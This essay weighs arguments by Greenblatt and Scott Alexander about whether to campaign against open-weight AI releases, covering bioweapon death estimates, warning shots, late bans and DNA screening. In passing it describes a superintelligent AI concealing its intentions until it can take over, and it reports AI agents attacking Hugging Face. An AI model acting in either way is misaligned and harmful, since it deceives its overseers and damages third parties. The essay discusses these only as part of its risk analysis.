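Some people who fear an AI catastrophe would not campaign against open weights, at least for now. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in June 2025 that publishing dangerous models might do more good than harm, even though he expected people to die as a result. Scott Alexander argued in August 2026 that governments will act after a warning shot, a limited disaster that alarms the public, so campaigners should save their effort for dangers that give no warning. Both think a fight over open weights would use up a lot of political goodwill and attention that campaigners could put toward something else.

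### A hundred thousand deaths a year

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, Greenblatt considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Anthropic had recently released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model had this ability. Greenblatt estimates that publishing such models would kill around 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if nobody published them and closed models had good safeguards.

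"In expectation" means that the figure is an average over possible futures, and in most of them no large attack succeeds. Greenblatt puts the deaths from Covid at about 30 million and thinks these open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. At exactly 0.1 points, the sum is

30,000,000 × 0.001 = 30,000 deaths a year.

Reaching 100,000 requires an added chance of about 0.33 percentage points, or an average pandemic worse than Covid. Greenblatt may be assuming some of both. He expects rare, enormous outbreaks to account for much of the average, and he worries that one well-publicised attack could inspire others, as mass shootings do in the United States.

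If open models add 0.33 percentage points to the annual chance of such a pandemic, they would cause none in about 299 years out of 300. A campaigner who says that open models "will kill 100,000 people a year" therefore misdescribes the estimate, and will look wrong after the first year without such a pandemic.

Greenblatt calls the number quite uncertain, mainly because it depends on how many fairly competent bioterrorists there are. Other forecasts don't resolve this uncertainty. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate among 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting.

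That increase is larger than Greenblatt's, but it is for a much smaller disaster. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the extra 1.2 percentage points would add 1,200 expected deaths a year. The two estimates agree if the average epidemic of this kind kills about eight million. The experts were also judging what models could do, not whether anyone had published the weights. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after the laboratory trial in which AI made no significant difference to novices' performance.

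A reader of Greenblatt's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the figure with past deaths from epidemics and pandemics, which killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. That rate would mean 2.36 million deaths a year today, and another 100,000 would add about 4%. The comparison makes the estimate less startling, but that many more deaths would still be a terrible result of publishing model weights.

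Greenblatt doubts that the economic benefits of publishing weights would outweigh the expected deaths. He values each life at 1 to 10 million dollars, including the wider economic damage of a pandemic, which makes the expected loss 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars a year. To make up for that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1% more than selling access to the same model would.

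### Why he wouldn't fight the releases

For Greenblatt, the larger danger of an AI takeover changes the result. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected share of humanity killed by a takeover and other causes at perhaps 20%. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is more than 1.6 billion expected deaths. To offset a year of bioweapon risk, open models would have to reduce this toll by only about one part in 16,000.

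He thinks they probably do, by helping outside safety researchers and showing the public and governments what AI can do.

But an effect that small could easily be in the opposite direction. Greenblatt mentions that open models may help outsiders advance AI's general abilities, which he thinks is probably bad. If publishing raised the larger risk by one part in 16,000 on balance, it would cause twice as many deaths as the bioweapon estimate alone. Nobody can measure such a small change. Greenblatt says he doesn't fully justify his view, so a reader who accepts all his numbers can still reach the opposite conclusion.

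One reader thought he had overestimated the research benefit, because safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large models and mostly worked with versions with 8 or 32 billion weights. If that is right, developers could publish small models and keep the largest private with little loss to safety research. Someone replied that this was uncertain, but that people did use a Llama model with 70 billion weights and would probably move to bigger ones.

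Greenblatt adds that open models would matter much less for safety if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed ones. Campaigners could ask for that access without opposing open models.

He does not endorse the releases. He calls them "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and he thinks a company that published such a model would be acting aggressively unless an impartial body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision. His advice is about where to spend effort. By advocacy he means op-eds, lobbying, organising employees and online campaigns, not simply saying that a release is a bad idea.

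| What Greenblatt would not campaign on | What he would say, where it is true |
|---|---|
| Companies should adopt a rule against publishing models that substantially help amateurs make these weapons | This company published a model that exceeded its own limit |
| This release did great net harm because it helps amateurs | This company's tests are shoddy and it hasn't justified its limits |
| This company's limit should apply at a lower level of ability | This company weakened its rules without a serious explanation |

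The advice in the right-hand column is easier to defend, since people who disagree about open weights can still agree that a company should keep its word. But it gives campaigners little to say about the least careful developers, who never promised to withhold anything and so have no promise to break. Campaigners could still criticise those developers' tests, and Greenblatt would press any company that publishes such models to filter virology out of the training data and support stricter screening of DNA orders.

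He is not persuaded by the argument that an early win would set a precedent, which was a large part of MIRI's case in 2024. He thinks campaigners would be starting a big fight over a demand they only half believe in, and that winning might not matter much.

He thinks publishing weights will probably become bad once a model can speed up AI research significantly, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy itself and keep itself running without human help. He also expects it to be bad to publish the weights of a model that significantly speeds up research on new biological weapons, though he is less sure of this. The employees who signed the pacing statement in July 2026 thought automated AI research might be close, so models may reach the first of these thresholds soon.

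Even then, Greenblatt isn't sure campaigning would be useful, because he guesses companies and governments won't want to publish such models. That guess is a lot to take on trust, because he concedes in a footnote that a company might profit from giving away a model at any level of ability, and none of the main participants in that summer's debate named a test result that would stop them.

### Alexander's foreshock

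In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander argues from how governments behave. He says people hate to prepare for a disaster and love to react, or overreact, once it has happened, and gives 9/11, Covid and the attack on Hugging Face as examples. He concludes that campaigners should press for early action only when waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late. His argument doesn't depend on whether open models make a takeover less likely.

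An AI takeover passes that test. A superintelligent AI would hide its intentions until it was ready, much as Japan did before Pearl Harbor, and the research needed to prevent a takeover could take years. Alexander thinks the misuse of open models fails the test, for reasons that come down to three premises:

1. The harm that people can do with open models will grow gradually.
2. A limited disaster will come before a huge one and push governments to act.
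3. Acting at that point will be enough.

Alexander expects hacking to cause some billions of dollars in damage and a few lawsuits, followed by a panic in which governments ban open-weight AI. He finds biological attacks scarier, but most bioterrorists are bad at carrying them out. The median number of deaths is zero on Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by people outside government. He argues that AI will make such people twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, so a campaign of anthrax letters that would have killed one person would kill two. He is confident that the government would then "go into panic mode and ban everything".

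### Whether the small disaster comes first

Alexander himself raises the best counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase.

The chance of that depends on the number of attempts and the time available. If attempts that investigators would trace to an open model happen at random, an average of *r* times a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). The rates here are invented.

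| Traceable attempts per year | Chance of no warning if the interval is 3 months | Chance of no warning if it is a year |
|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 88% | 61% |
| 2 | 61% | 14% |
| 5 | 29% | 1% |

Alexander expects AI to make attacks more common as well as deadlier, which would make a warning more likely. But investigators may never connect many of those attempts to AI.

His anthrax example also leaves out the most important case, a virus that spreads from person to person. Greenblatt's estimate comes mostly from such viruses. Anthrax letters may kill only one or two people, but the first successful release of one of these viruses could itself be the catastrophe.

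Alexander's fallback is that hacking alone will get governments' attention. For this to help, governments would have to treat damage to computers as a reason to restrict models that could help with biology, and so far there is little sign of this. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large providers to be able to shut down their models or cut off customers. Zvi pointed out in *AI #179 Part 2* that open-weight models can't have a kill switch and that the bill exempts them. A few weeks later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent welcomed the weights of Meta's Muse Glimmer as "another win for American innovation" (quoted in Zvi's *AI #181*).

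This isn't a fair test of Alexander's theory, because the model that attacked Hugging Face was closed and Muse Glimmer is small. The British cyber agency's warning in November is a closer test, since it involved open models, but it has not led Washington to restrict their release. Alexander could reply that the damage was far less than the billions of dollars he had in mind, and he may turn out to be right. But if governments ignore small disasters, the first one they act on will be fairly large. Zvi expects no serious reaction until something catastrophic happens, or at least until people "get hurt for real".

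Holly Elmore doesn't count on getting a warning at all. "The next warning shot is the shot," she told The Inside View.

### What a later ban would leave behind

Even a government that acted quickly could only stop new releases. The copies people already had would remain, including copies of the model that caused the disaster. Alexander doesn't explain how a ban would deal with them.

His own numbers give a rough idea of the problem. Suppose the foreshock comes when open models make attackers twice as effective, that their effect then grows at a steady rate towards 1,000 times, and that developers keep publishing until a ban takes effect. The best model left in public hands would multiply attackers' effectiveness by

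2 × 500^(delay before the ban ÷ time from 2× to 1,000×).

| Delay before the ban | If going from 2× to 1,000× takes three years | If it takes one year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.4× | 9.5× |
| 6 months | 5.6× | 45× |
| 12 months | 16× | 1,000× |

The third premise holds up fairly well if AI progress is slow and lawmakers pass a ban quickly. Attackers would then keep a tool that makes them a few times as effective, which is bad but limited. But if progress is fast and lawmakers need a year, the model that the ban was meant to prevent will be out before the ban passes.

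The table makes the ban look better than it is. It is based on the assumptions that every publisher stops, although an American law can't bind Moonshot or Z.ai, and that nobody trains the published models further.

A defender of Alexander's view might reply that old models fall behind. This is a good answer for hacking, because defenders with newer closed models can find and fix the flaws that an old open model can exploit, while attackers would have only the old model if the ban worked. In biology, a newer model doesn't make an old one's advice less dangerous. If the old model can guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus, it still can five years later, unless somebody has made the virus harder to produce or easier to stop.

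Defences may improve in that time, and open models might help. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* suggested in April 2026 that organisations could fine-tune open models close to Mythos's level to make their own software more secure. Such models would also make the danger easier to assess, since outsiders would not have to rely on a single company's judgement. Zvi thought in July that open models would probably match Mythos within a year. He expected that patches would prevent some attacks by then, but that others would succeed.

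Greenblatt thinks the most important defense against biological attacks is better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which laboratories buy from specialist companies. He thinks this screening, with serious checks on who the customers are, could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs. Screening would not be enough once AI can help with advanced weapons research. He guesses that filtering virology out of an open model's training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, even though an attacker could train the model on the missing material.

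Screening has a large advantage over a ban on releases because it also works against people who already have the weights. It needn't divide people over openness, since even Zuckerberg favours controls on physical materials. Someone who accepts Alexander's advice about open weights can still campaign for screening before anything goes wrong.

A late ban could also be harsher than an early limit. If dangerous copies are already on people's computers, a frightened government may start searching those computers. Zvi fears such surveillance, or worse, and argues that never releasing the model "would have kept everyone a lot more free". This should trouble Alexander, who likes open models because they could let people enter the AI future as "free yeomen" instead of "corporate serfs". He expects governments to overreact, and an overreaction would probably restrict harmless open models too. A narrow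 capability threshold adopted in advance might protect more of what he values.

His argument is therefore fairly strong for hacking, where a damaging but limited attack is likely to come first and defenders can recover. For a pandemic virus, relying on it means gambling that there will be a warning and that people will then act within months.

### What campaigners save by keeping quiet

Campaigning before a disaster would hurt the campaigners politically, though neither writer measures how much. Alexander thinks that fighting the large coalition behind the July letter at that stage would "burn 100% of our political capital" and fail anyway. Greenblatt notes that open models are popular with several important groups.

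The AI Policy Institute's polls suggest that the wider public may be less attached to open-weight models. Campaigning against them is likely to do the most harm to safety researchers who need the goodwill of programmers and AI companies, and less to a group that mainly speaks to voters.

Staying neutral may also help less than Alexander hopes. He reports that most AI safety organisations have kept quiet about open weights, and that some supporters of open weights still suspect them of leading the opposition. Legislation meets similar suspicion. Zvi says the first analysis he saw of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress about catastrophic risks from AI, accepted that the bill would not kill open source but called it awful because a regulator could change the thresholds later. A group can expect to be accused of threatening open weights if it supports almost any binding rule on powerful AI.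 Alexander would still support good policies that happen to harm open weights, as long as their backers admit the harm.

Campaigners also need to be organised before a warning shot comes. People have told Elmore to wait for one because the public will then rise up without much help. She agrees that advocacy will be easier afterwards, but says that lasting movements rarely begin spontaneously and usually depend on people who had already organised and could use the moment.

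People can prepare without campaigning publicly. Zvi relays Dave Kasten's suggestion that people write a "February 2020 checklist", a plan for what they will do if a crisis begins. For open weights, this could include a short draft law with a definition of the models covered, the duties of hosting sites and an expiry date. With such a draft, lawmakers might need three months to act instead of twelve, which in the faster scenario above is the difference between 9.5× and 1,000×.

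Alexander proposes telling people, "here is our honest prediction, but we take no action". One of Greenblatt's readers similarly argued that some people should call the releases a terrible idea in advance, so that they have credibility after things go wrong. Elmore's interviewer on The Inside View thought that people who had worried about pandemics before Covid earned some respect for it.

A correct prediction makes a forecaster more credible only if it could have turned out wrong. A commenter called Aleph, quoted by Zvi, predicts that open-weight AI will "cause a bunch of disasters" and vindicate those who warned about it. This prediction gives no date or size, so almost anything could seem to confirm it. A more useful prediction would be: "There is a 30% chance that by the end of 2027, a cyberattack carried out with an open-weight model will cost its victims more than a billion dollars."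 The 30% is only an example. A forecaster who gives such a number loses little credibility if the attack doesn't happen, and anyone can check the prediction later.

People can also state the danger when officials ask about it. At a Canadian parliamentary committee, Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, questioned whether models should be open if they might help someone create a bioweapon more powerful than any before. He granted that openness has benefits and said "we should open source all the ones we can that don't impose those risks", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Legislators can understand that condition without taking a side for or against open models in general.

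Warning people without asking for anything can make the warning seem insincere. Elmore said that outsiders were confused to see people who called AI dangerous working closely with the companies that build it, and wondered whether those people believed their own warnings. A listener may react the same way to someone who predicts deaths from open models but proposes no limit on releasing them. Anyone who follows Alexander's advice should therefore explain why they aren't campaigning, including that they expect a campaign to fail.
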